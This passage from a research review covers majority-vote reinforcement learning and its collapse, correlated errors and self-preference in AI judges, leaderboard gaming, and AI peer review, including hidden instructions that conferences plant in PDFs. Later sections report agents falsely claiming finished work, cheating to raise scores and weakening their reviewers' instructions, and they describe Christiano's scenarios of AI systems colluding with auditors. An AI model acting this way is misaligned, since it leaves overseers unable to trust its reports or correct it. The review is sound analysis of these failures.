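The average reward on a problem is the share of solutions that end in the most common answer. A model that solved every problem every time would earn the maximum of 1. So would a model that answered "1" to every problem without using the question, because its 32 solutions would always agree. A model that tries to solve the problems and gives its most common answer 60% of the time earns only 0.6. In Keynes's contest, any face can win if all the entrants expect it to, but it is much harder for the entrants to coordinate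 on a face than for samples from a single model to agree on an answer.

### Rise and collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on competition problems from outside those sets. Majority-vote training worked about as well as training on true answers with two of the sets. With all three, accuracy under majority-vote training peaked at roughly double the base model's.

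The third set, DAPO, is harder. It has 17,398 problems, most of them from a competition-training website. Accuracy at first rose about as fast as it did in training with true answers. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the level that training with true answers eventually reached, then collapsed as the model's reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem, along with some incoherent text. One problem was to count the positive perfect squares below 2023 that are divisible by 5. There are eight, but the model's whole response was the word "espionage" and a boxed 1.

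At 16 problems per step, the model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems by the peak. That is less than one pass through the set, so repeated problems did not start the decline. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On the easier MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed only after more than two passes.

A small labelled set was enough to show when to stop training. The researchers held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, from training and checked the model's answers to them against the correct ones as training progressed. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on every other test set, so a developer who stopped at that peak would have kept almost all of the gain.

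Two other changes, neither of which needs true answers, prevented the collapse for the length of the experiments. In one, the researchers used the base model's stored majority answers as labels throughout training. Training was stable and reached similar accuracy. Giving the same answer to every problem no longer earns a high reward under this method, because the stored labels differ from problem to problem. In the other, they trained only on the third of DAPO where the base model's answers agreed most. The model did not collapse in three passes, and it was nearly as accurate as one trained with true answers on the full set. Its reward quickly settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain from a shortcut. Shafayat and colleagues note that it might still collapse with longer training.

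### Which models and subjects collapse

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, repeated the experiment with three models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. As accuracy collapsed, the number of different final answers in a batch of problems fell rapidly, until a model gave the same answer to every problem in a batch. After ten passes through the training problems, agreement was high and accuracy was close to zero. A 14-billion-parameter model also declined, but only late in training.

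Ye and colleagues also traced the damage to the final answer. The model's probabilities for the answer moved sharply away from their starting values, while those for the reasoning before it moved slowly. When the researchers applied the update only to the reasoning, the model did not collapse. It also did not collapse when they gave the answer a quarter of its normal weight, but at three-quarters it collapsed rapidly. The final answer is a tiny part of the text, but changing it is the most direct way to raise the reward.

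The outcome is milder when the model trains on a few problems over and over. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and tested it on the same problems. The share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster than in training on true answers. Accuracy levelled off when that share reached its ceiling, at around step 125. It had risen from 7.5% to 22.1%, compared with 62.7% for training on true answers, though the 62.7% probably includes some memorized answers. Shafayat and colleagues saw the same kind of plateau on these problems. They attribute it to the model soon giving the same answer almost every time on all 30 problems, after which the reward no longer changes the model.

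On problems that a model usually gets wrong, majority-vote training can also remove the correct answers it used to find occasionally. In one of Ye and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.2-3B solved 7 of the 30 AIME problems at least once in 16 attempts before the training and only 2 afterwards, although the accuracy of an average attempt hardly changed. The training helped on much easier school problems, which the model already usually got right, raising its average accuracy from 69% to 86%.

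Taking more samples does not solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two sources of error in a vote. The sampled majority can differ by chance from the answer the model is most likely to give, or that answer can itself be wrong. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote of 31 samples is then wrong about 13% of the time, and a vote of 63 about 5%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are wrong about 87% and 95% of the time. Larger samples reduce chance errors, but they also make the vote more likely to be wrong when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Nobody can tell whether that answer is correct without outside information.

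The outcome also varies by model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With the majority-vote reward, only a mathematics-specialized Qwen model made lasting gains, in mathematics and in science. A general Qwen model with 3 billion parameters improved on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its responses converged on a single output. The other models failed entirely. Llama-3.2-3B benefited from the vote only after the researchers trained its base version on solutions that included the full reasoning. Solutions without the reasoning did not have this effect.

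He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) report in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that performance rises and then falls with every reward that a model derives from its own outputs. The timing of the fall depended mainly on whether the model's confident answers were right to begin with, and much less on training settings. The researchers propose using the number of steps before collapse as a quick test of how much a model would gain from training on true answers.

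### Why training on wrong votes can work

He and colleagues explain the early gains as sharpening, in which training strengthens the model's existing preferences. This account fits much of the evidence, but it doesn't fully explain why majority answers improved. If training only enlarged each majority, the majority answers would stay the same. In Zuo and colleagues' paper introducing TTRL, the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of 500 problems rose from 66.4% to 85.2% correct.

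Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain how training can improve a model's answer to a problem even when the majority vote on it is wrong. Each training step updates the model's shared weights with the sum of the adjustments from every problem in the batch. With 64 to 128 problems in a batch, a problem's own adjustment caused less than 1% of the change in the model's response to that problem, so a wrong label has little effect on its own problem. In the first batch of their main run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems they could analyse. They estimate that the combined update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those.

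An update is a list of numbers, one for each weight, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow. Wilson and colleagues compared the update from the majority vote with the one that true answers would have produced from the same responses, here called the true update. They wrote

vote update = (1 − β) × true update + misdirection

The *shrinkage* β is the fraction of the true update that is missing when the vote is the reward. *Misdirection* is the remaining component, which is at right angles to the true update. Shrinkage mostly slows learning, whereas misdirection changes what the model learns.

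Whether misdirection matters depends on how the errors add up. Arrows that point in unrelated directions largely cancel, and the length of their sum grows only with the square root of their number. Arrows with a direction in common add up in proportion to their number. Let *B* be the number of problems in the batch and ε the fraction with wrong labels. Let *c* be the average alignment between the errors on different problems, and *t* the average alignment between the true adjustments, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If a typical error is as large as a typical true adjustment, the length *R* of the misdirection relative to the true update is given by

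*R*² = ε × (1 + (ε*B* − 1)*c*) / (1 + (*B* − 1)*t*)

The next table shows *R* when 30% of labels are wrong and *t* is 0.02. Wilson and colleagues measured a value of *t* close to this at the start of training, on problems where the majority answer was correct.

| Problems in the batch | Misdirection with unrelated errors (*c* = 0) | Misdirection with shared errors (*c* = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
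| 256 | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.60 |

A large enough batch removes the misdirection at any error rate if the errors are unrelated. If the errors are shared, *R* approaches a floor of ε√(*c*/*t*), here 0.6, as the batch grows, much as adding judges to a panel stops improving its decisions when their errors are correlated.

If the errors are purely random and each solution's reward is flipped independently with probability ε, the expected update is (1 − 2ε) times what it would be with correct rewards. With 30% of rewards flipped, the model still moves in the right direction on average, but only 40% as far.

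### What the measurements found

To test this account, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed record of the adjustment each response would contribute, so they could use the same responses to calculate the update under any reward. They compared the directions of two updates by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the updates point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

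Even two true updates differ if they come from different problems. Their cosines were between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. The researchers therefore split the problems into halves and corrected for this noise:

corrected cosine = (vote with true) / √((true with true) × (vote with vote))

where each term is the cosine between an update from one half and an update from the other. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, this is 0.834/√(0.842 × 0.831), or about 1.00. Across five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013. (Sampling error can push an estimate above 1.) They were less precise for the Llama models. The interval for Llama-3.2-3B extended down to 0.92, which would be an angle of about 23 degrees.

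Wilson and colleagues then corrupted the true rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways. They flipped some at random, and they flipped the same proportion by choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones.

| Reward | Rewards that differ from the true ones | Corrected cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
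| 30% flipped at random | 30.8% | 1.04 |
| 10% flipped by length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| 20% flipped by length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 30% flipped by length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Random flips did not change the direction of the update. Flipping 30% by length turned it slightly away from the true update, because the same mistake recurred on every problem. The researchers also tested a learned reward model. Its corrected cosine was 0.98, close to 1, but its errors were strongly aligned across problems, so a larger batch would not remove them.

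These comparisons leave out problems that the model never solved in its 16 attempts, because true answers give no update there. Training on the majority vote still reinforces an answer to those problems. When Wilson and colleagues included them for Qwen3-4B-Base, the corrected cosine stayed near 1, at 0.985, but the misdirection in the batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the true update's length. Using the vote on very hard problems therefore adds much more noise to each step.

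Rahman and colleagues imitated the errors of a real vote more closely by replacing the true answer on a fraction of the training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced. Once half the answers were wrong, the Llama models got worse in both subjects and Qwen got worse on graph puzzles.

### From one update to a whole run

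The equivalence that Wilson and colleagues found holds for each update they examined, but training on true answers still produced a better model. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on the same problems in the same order, one with the majority vote as the reward and the other with true answers. After 20 steps, single-answer accuracy on the 500 test problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with the vote and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with the vote and to 84.5% with true answers. Training with the vote therefore produced about nine-tenths of the gain in single-answer accuracy but only a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy.

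Most of what the model learned from the vote was therefore sharpening, as He and colleagues' account predicts, but not all of it. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest test problems. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was right on 13 of those, nearly three times the rate at which majorities changed through resampling alone. Only 3 of the 68 majorities that had been right became wrong.

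Doubling the batch to 512 problems did not close the gap with true answers, so errors within single updates are probably not the main cause. Errors can also build up across steps. Over nine steps, the vote's errors had an average alignment of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates and 0.001 for a random reward. At an alignment of 0.03, the common part of the errors would outweigh the rest after about 33 steps (1/0.03). It would still be much weaker than the true signal, so these measurements alone do not predict a collapse. For that to happen, the errors would have to become more alike as training went on.

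In the collapsed models, "1" wins the vote on every problem, so nearly every label is wrong in the same way. One plausible path to this collapse starts with hard problems on which the model's answers are so scattered that a common small number can win with only a few votes. Because the model uses the same weights for all problems, each win makes that number slightly more likely on the others. The shared weights that let good labels repair a wrong majority would then also let one wrong answer spread.

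Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, so this step in the argument is still a conjecture. Their runs lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, or about 6,700 in all, which is roughly where Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run peaked. They report that the model's text became much more random after step 15, but they did not analyse that period. The collapsed DAPO model wrote almost random text, so this change could be an early sign of the same failure. The DAPO run also used only 16 problems per update. In the three models where Wilson and colleagues measured it, the common direction of the true adjustments began to dominate at 37 to 66 problems. Small batches may therefore have made the DAPO run more fragile, although unrelated errors can also cancel over many small steps.

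Wilson and colleagues expect repeated problems to be dangerous because the error on a given problem is in the same direction each time. The evidence is mixed. The collapse on MATH came after more than two passes through the data, but models trained repeatedly on the same 30 problems reached a plateau instead. A very small set seems to limit the damage because the model soon gives the same answer every time it attempts a given problem, which stops the updates and leaves its wrong answers in place.

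Wilson and colleagues also found that using stored labels slows learning. At step 20, they relabelled the model's responses with the base model's majority answers. These were right on 33% of problems, almost as often as the current model's votes (35%), but they produced only 63% of the true update, compared with 98% for the current model's votes. However, stored labels stay fixed during training, so they can't get worse if the model collapses.

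Even an update in the right direction may not teach a model much. At the start of training, the updates from the majority vote and from the true answers agreed for both Llama models, yet Llama did badly with the majority-vote reward in Rahman and colleagues' experiments. They found that Llama often reached correct answers through reasoning that did not support them, and that even training on true answers taught it less that carried over to new problems. Qwen models, by contrast, can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, so some of their gains may owe little to the vote.

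### How far the condition extends beyond mathematics

The experiments suggest that majority-vote training drifts away from correct answers when its wrong labels push the model in the same direction, either across the problems in a batch or from one step to the next. The error rate affects the strength of that push but does not reliably predict the drift by itself. Yue and Vance's experiment used a different kind of reward but fits this pattern, since only the judge's consistent mistakes spread to new questions.

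Majority voting requires answers that a program can extract and compare, and He and colleagues point out that many general tasks have no suitable rule for deciding when two answers agree. Training on mathematics can still improve other skills, however. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, majority-vote training on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on a programming benchmark from 4.6% to 18.4%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning stayed at about 44%. These scores come from the best point in training, which the researchers picked using problems with known answers.

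A model's answers are more likely to share an error in subjects where it has absorbed a common misconception. A model that had learned an outdated rule about a drug, for example, would probably apply it to many patients. Its answers would agree, the vote would reward them, and each wrong label would strengthen the rule. Wilson and colleagues expect rewards based on true answers to have their greatest advantage in such subjects, but they trained only on mathematics. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence.

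A developer cannot detect shared errors from votes alone, or from the scores of a panel of judges alone. Wilson and colleagues could measure how closely errors aligned only because they had a reference answer for every problem. Weighting votes by the results of tool checks would add some outside evidence. Otherwise, a developer needs true answers to at least a sample of problems from the same subject, since a sample of mathematics problems would not reveal a misconception about drugs.

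## Observations of deployed graders, leaderboards and reviewers

Public benchmarks record how hundreds of commercial and open models answered questions with known answers, and several teams have used these results to measure how often different models make the same mistake. The evidence on other graders in use, such as leaderboards and conference reviewers, comes mostly from audits, surveys and first-hand accounts, few of which have a comparison group.

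### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so they would match a third of the time by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

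When two models both missed a question, they were slightly more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, but accuracy made a bigger difference. On Helm, coming from the same company raised this agreement rate by about 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 74% of the time. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, agreed on more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed.

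The formula for a panel of judges depends on the correlation between their errors, *c*. The closest measurement comes from 20 models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand and counted a model's difference from their rating as its error. For two typical models from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. At that value, even a very large panel is only about as good as one and a half independent judges. The true correlation is probably lower, because a mistake in the human rating appears as an error in every model. If the human mistakes were as large as the models', the measured correlation would be 0.5 even if all the mistakes were independent.

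Shared mistakes distort the scores when one model marks another's answers. Suppose a judge uses its own answers as the key and gets 80 of 100 questions right. A weaker model gets 60 right, including 58 that the judge also got right, so it loses credit for 2 correct answers. Both are wrong on 18 questions, and if they give the same wrong answer on 60% of these, the weaker model gains credit for about 11 wrong answers. Its score rises from 60 to 69. A stronger model with 90 correct answers, 78 of them on questions the judge got right, loses credit for 12 and gains about 5, so it scores 83. The judge's marking shrinks the true gap between the two models from 30 points to 14. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and found that the judges consistently overrated weaker models, especially those from their own company, and underrated stronger ones.

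The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Shared errors are only part of the reason, because even firms that ranked applicants perfectly would all interview the same quarter and leave out the other 75%.

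Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine judges marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, which gave the researchers each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge:

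similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% means a similarity of only about 0.47.

Nine AI judges all gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). Leaderboards that use AI judges, such as Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, therefore cannot avoid favouritism just by leaving the judge out of the ranking. The result is a correlation,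 because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its abilities.

Goel and colleagues also found that, among 130 models, more capable models from different developers made more similar mistakes, and that question difficulty explained little of this trend. If the trend has continued since early 2025, the errors of a panel of today's best models are more correlated than these figures suggest.

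### Preference for AI-written text and for a judge's own text

Questions of taste have no answer key, so researchers compare AI judges with people. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, asked five language models to choose between items based on short texts. Each pair of texts described the same product, research paper or film, with one text written by a person and the other by a model. The models saw every pair in both orders.

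| Text | Written by | People who chose the AI text | Models that chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Product description | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstract | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstract | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summary | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summary | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's. The human figures come from 13 research assistants, six for each kind of text, and the researchers call them preliminary. The small sample can't easily explain the large gap for product descriptions, but the gaps for abstracts and film summaries are less certain.

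*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the same data to look for an additional preference for a model's own text. Five models served as both writers and judges. On average, the share of choices that went to a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points higher than the share that went to the other models' texts (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The analysis had about an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 3.4 points, so it could have missed a smaller one. Replacing a judge with another firm's model would therefore leave most of the preference for AI-written text in place.

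Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 newer models and found large differences between them. The models answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two further models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all the answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and a choice counted only if it stayed the same when the order changed. The measure of bias is

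self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer − share in which it chose a given answer by another model

where the second share comes from pairs that did not include the judge's own answer. The last column of the table shows how often each judge recognised the better answer when the scores were at least 2.5 points apart.

| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference, in points | Recognised the better answer |
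|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 0.7% | −0.1 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 | 84% |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. The average over all 20 is only +1.7 points, which is consistent with Żatuchin's results. A developer who relies on a single judge could still pick a biased one, and a judge's ability to recognise good answers did not predict whether it was fair. A bias near zero can also be misleading, because a judge that chooses by position may show little preference for its own answers. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders less than 1% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from a coin flip, so it was almost certainly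 choosing by position.

The baseline can't remove general preferences for a style, although Yang and colleagues intended it to do that as well. They count every pair of outside answers in both directions, so the baseline always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent, whatever style the judge likes. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The definition of equal quality is also limited because it depends on two AI judges. When three experts grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality, their groups matched the automatic labels for about 80% of pairs.

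### Judges that apply many rules at once

Developers often give a judge model a list of rules instead of asking which answer it prefers. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published rules for its models. For each of 500 conversations, a judge decided whether the AI's reply broke any rule on the full list and, in separate calls, whether it broke each individual rule. The two procedures should agree, since a reply violates the full list if it breaks any one rule.

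AI judges often reached different verdicts when they saw one rule at a time than when they saw the whole list. In one conversation, a user asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the AI said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it saw only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it saw the whole list. With two rules, the two procedures disagreed on roughly 10–30% of conversations, depending on the judge. With all 57 rules, they disagreed on 40–80%.

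Part of this growth would occur even if context had no effect. A judge that wrongly reported a violation 2% of the time on any single rule would report at least one false violation in 4% of conversations with two rules and in 68% with 57. But random false alarms cannot explain why judges reported fewer violations of individual rules when those rules appeared in the full list. The rate of reported violations changed significantly for 65–79% of the rules, depending on the judge, and it almost always fell. Many of the largest changes were in style rules, such as being concise, but all six judges also reported fewer violations of a safety-critical rule that forbids a model from pursuing goals it was not given.

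The judges' overall verdicts rarely contradicted the verdicts they gave on individual rules in the same response, so they could combine verdicts correctly. The inconsistency arose because they judged individual rules differently when they saw the whole list. Making the judge go through every rule in order reduced the inconsistency in three models and increased it in two. The rules have no agreed answers, so the study doesn't show which verdicts were right, but a consistent shift towards leniency is a shared error. Liao and colleagues point out that training pipelines usually score rules one at a time, so a model may learn from stricter verdicts than the same judge would give with the whole list in view.

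### A leaderboard with human votes

Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023 and became the standard public ranking of language models, is based on human votes. A user writes a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Yang and colleagues wrongly describe the ranking as relying on automated evaluation. The site converts the votes into scores that adjust for the strength of each model's opponents. Developers can choose and train models according to their results on the site, so the ranking can influence the models it ranks.

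*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons of 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the leaderboard's organisers let a few companies test unreleased versions privately and withhold the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good, the best score would, on average, be about two standard errors above their true level by chance alone. When the versions differ in quality, private testing also helps a company find the better ones, so part of the gain is real.

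The companies also received very different amounts of data. The researchers estimated that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of all the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In an experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70% raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena-Hard takes its prompts from the same source and uses an AI judge to score answers. This shows that a model can adapt to this kind of test, but not how many human votes it would gain or whether it would become more useful elsewhere.

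In the audit, the researchers directly observed the private versions and the unequal number of comparisons. They inferred that companies trained on the data and that the ranking moved away from general quality as a result. No second Arena without private testing exists for comparison, and the companies with the most comparisons also had the most money and some of the best models. Several of the researchers disclose that they worked at Cohere, whose models compete in the ranking.

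The organisers promised in a December 2024 policy to show models at a consistent rate, but Singh and colleagues say they still noticed differences afterwards. They recommended that the organisers publish every score, limit each company to about three private versions at a time, and choose comparisons according to how uncertain the scores are. They also recommended applying the same removal standards to open and closed models and publishing a full list of removals. The site had officially retired 47 models but had stopped showing 205. Removing models can make scores less reliable, because the site ranks models that never met by comparing their results against common opponents.

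### AI-written reviews at research conferences

AI-written reviews bring a conference closer to a closed loop. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 75,800 reviews of papers under consideration for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. A text classifier from the company Pangram labelled 21% of them fully AI-generated. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), the classifier found signs of AI writing or editing in another 39%. The two papers disagree about whether the conference allowed AI-written reviews, which matters because a ban gives reviewers a reason to disguise them.

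In the ICLR data, AI-generated reviews of different papers were only slightly more alike than other reviews. The difference was much clearer when Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 of the papers. On a scale where 1 means identical, reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 when AI agents wrote them and 0.81 when the conference's reviewers did. The AI agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. Some of that gap could be noise in the human scores, since human reviewers often disagree about a paper.

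Human review scores also predicted the conference's decisions better than AI review scores did. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time with human reviews and 71% with AI reviews, counting ties as half. But the people who made the decisions had read those reviews and may have given less weight to the ones that looked AI-written. The result also measures agreement with the decisions, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the research.

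Baumann and colleagues then tested the effect of revising papers to suit an AI reviewer. They gave a language model each paper's source file and AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper, with no human checking. The rewritten papers scored 0.45 points higher on average with AI reviewers and were more similar to one another. The research had not changed, though clearer writing might justify some of the increase. The experiment did not measure how many authors revise papers this way.

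*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) reports a rare randomized experiment on reviewing rules, run in 2026 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. Some papers and reviewers were randomly assigned to one of two policies. One banned language models entirely. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. The policies had almost no effect on acceptance rates (27.0% and 26.5%) or average scores (3.31 and 3.32). Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5–7% longer.

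Many reviewers broke the rules, so the experiment compares two policies rather than reviews written with and without AI. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported a forbidden use. Pangram's classifier estimated that humans wrote 52.2% of reviews under the ban and 37.0% under the permissive policy. If the policy changed how only 15% of reviews were written, a 0.3-point effect of AI on those reviews' scores would change the overall average by less than 0.05 points. The classifier's figures are uncertain because Saha and colleagues found that such classifiers often mistake human reviews polished by AI for AI-written ones.

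ICML's organisers hid instructions for language models in the PDFs of submitted papers, which could reveal that a reviewer had given the file to a model. They identified about 1% of all reviews as violations by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a penalty. The method misses anyone who removes the hidden text or writes the review from a model's summary, so 1% is best read as a minimum.

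Other evidence suggests that AI reviews can be better than human ones. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), an AI judge gave much higher scores to reviews written by GPT and Qwen models than to human reviews from ICLR and the journal *Nature Communications*. Given the preferences that Laurito and colleagues found, these scores are weak evidence of quality. King and Worthington (2026) made a tougher comparison in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. The human reviews they used were written by well-paid experts and had been judged unusually good by editors and authors, and they found the AI reviews better on every measure they tried.

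People's ratings of AI reviews are mixed but often favourable. King and Worthington cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal in which two editors, who did not know which reviews came from AI, rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In another study, of 119 articles in *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The AAAI conference added a labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers in 2026. Survey respondents preferred these to human reviews on six of nine criteria, but thought them more likely to contain technical errors.

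Reviews that are good individually can still be poor as a set. If four AI reviewers each find more real problems than a typical human reviewer but all miss the same flaw, authors get better advice, but the conference loses its chance to catch that flaw. None of these comparisons measures how often this happens.

### AI reviewers that read other AIs' reports

Software and research teams increasingly ask one AI agent to check another's work. The reviewer often sees both the work and a report on it written by the agent under review. Redwood Research's April 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how this arrangement failed in practice. Its author had mostly used two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, in long autonomous projects on difficult tasks.

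The agents often left out the harder parts of a task and then reported that they had finished. A separate AI reviewer caught many of these problems, but it sometimes accepted the agents' reports that the work was complete, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. When the agents started their own reviewers, they sometimes wrote instructions that made the review less critical.

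In one case, several agents had worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and the author asked another model to combine their approaches. One approach was plainly cheating, which made its score look much better. The model combining them did not point this out clearly, and the author spent time refining the combined result. When asked directly, the model immediately said there had been cheating. Because it had already recognised the problem, a more knowledgeable reviewer might not have helped.

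The author found that a reviewer's rating could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which agents cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. This matters for any system that runs several agents and keeps the work its reviewer rates highest. The author sometimes used such a system and found that it helped finish tasks, but it also selects convincing reports over honest work whenever the reviewer cannot tell them apart.

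The author observed these failures but inferred their cause. The author suspects that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded work that only looked successful, which would fit the training experiments with AI judges. But nobody trained a second version of these models with better grading for comparison, and the author says it is often hard to tell a misplaced motive from a lack of ability. The post gives no overall failure rate, and the author warns that these problems would be far less common in ordinary programming with close supervision.

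Anthropic described both models as well aligned in its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's behaviour and safety. The Redwood Research author's experience was less favourable, though the two accounts may cover different tasks. The author also suspects that Anthropic improved behaviour on its tests more than behaviour in general. A newer model can look more honest on a fixed set of tests because the tasks have become easy for it, while still exaggerating its results on work at the limit of its abilities.

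## Scenarios and simulations of an economy graded by AI

When an AI reviewer accepts an agent's false claim that it finished a project, the person who ordered the work can still check the files. Several researchers have asked what would happen if AI systems also did the auditing, investing and regulating, and people could no longer check the results themselves.

### Christiano's stories of good reports and bad outcomes

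In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasts goals that are easy to measure with related goals that are not. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and so is raising people's wealth on paper compared with increasing the resources they control. Trial and error works well when results are quick to measure, so he expects machine learning to speed up progress on easily measured goals far more than on the others. A police force could then suppress complaints instead of preventing crime.

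At first, people correct such failures by improving the measures and banning abuses. They lose influence when this work becomes too complex for them and they hand it to AI systems, which also learn by trial and error to improve something easy to measure.

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) describes a hypothetical economy in which AI systems run factories, write audits and invest on the basis of those audits. People no longer understand the factories, so they rely on results such as sales and account balances. Early on, an AI adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory's AI colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that match no revenue. People fix these problems fairly easily by penalising systems whose fraud is discovered later, correcting false audit figures, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras.

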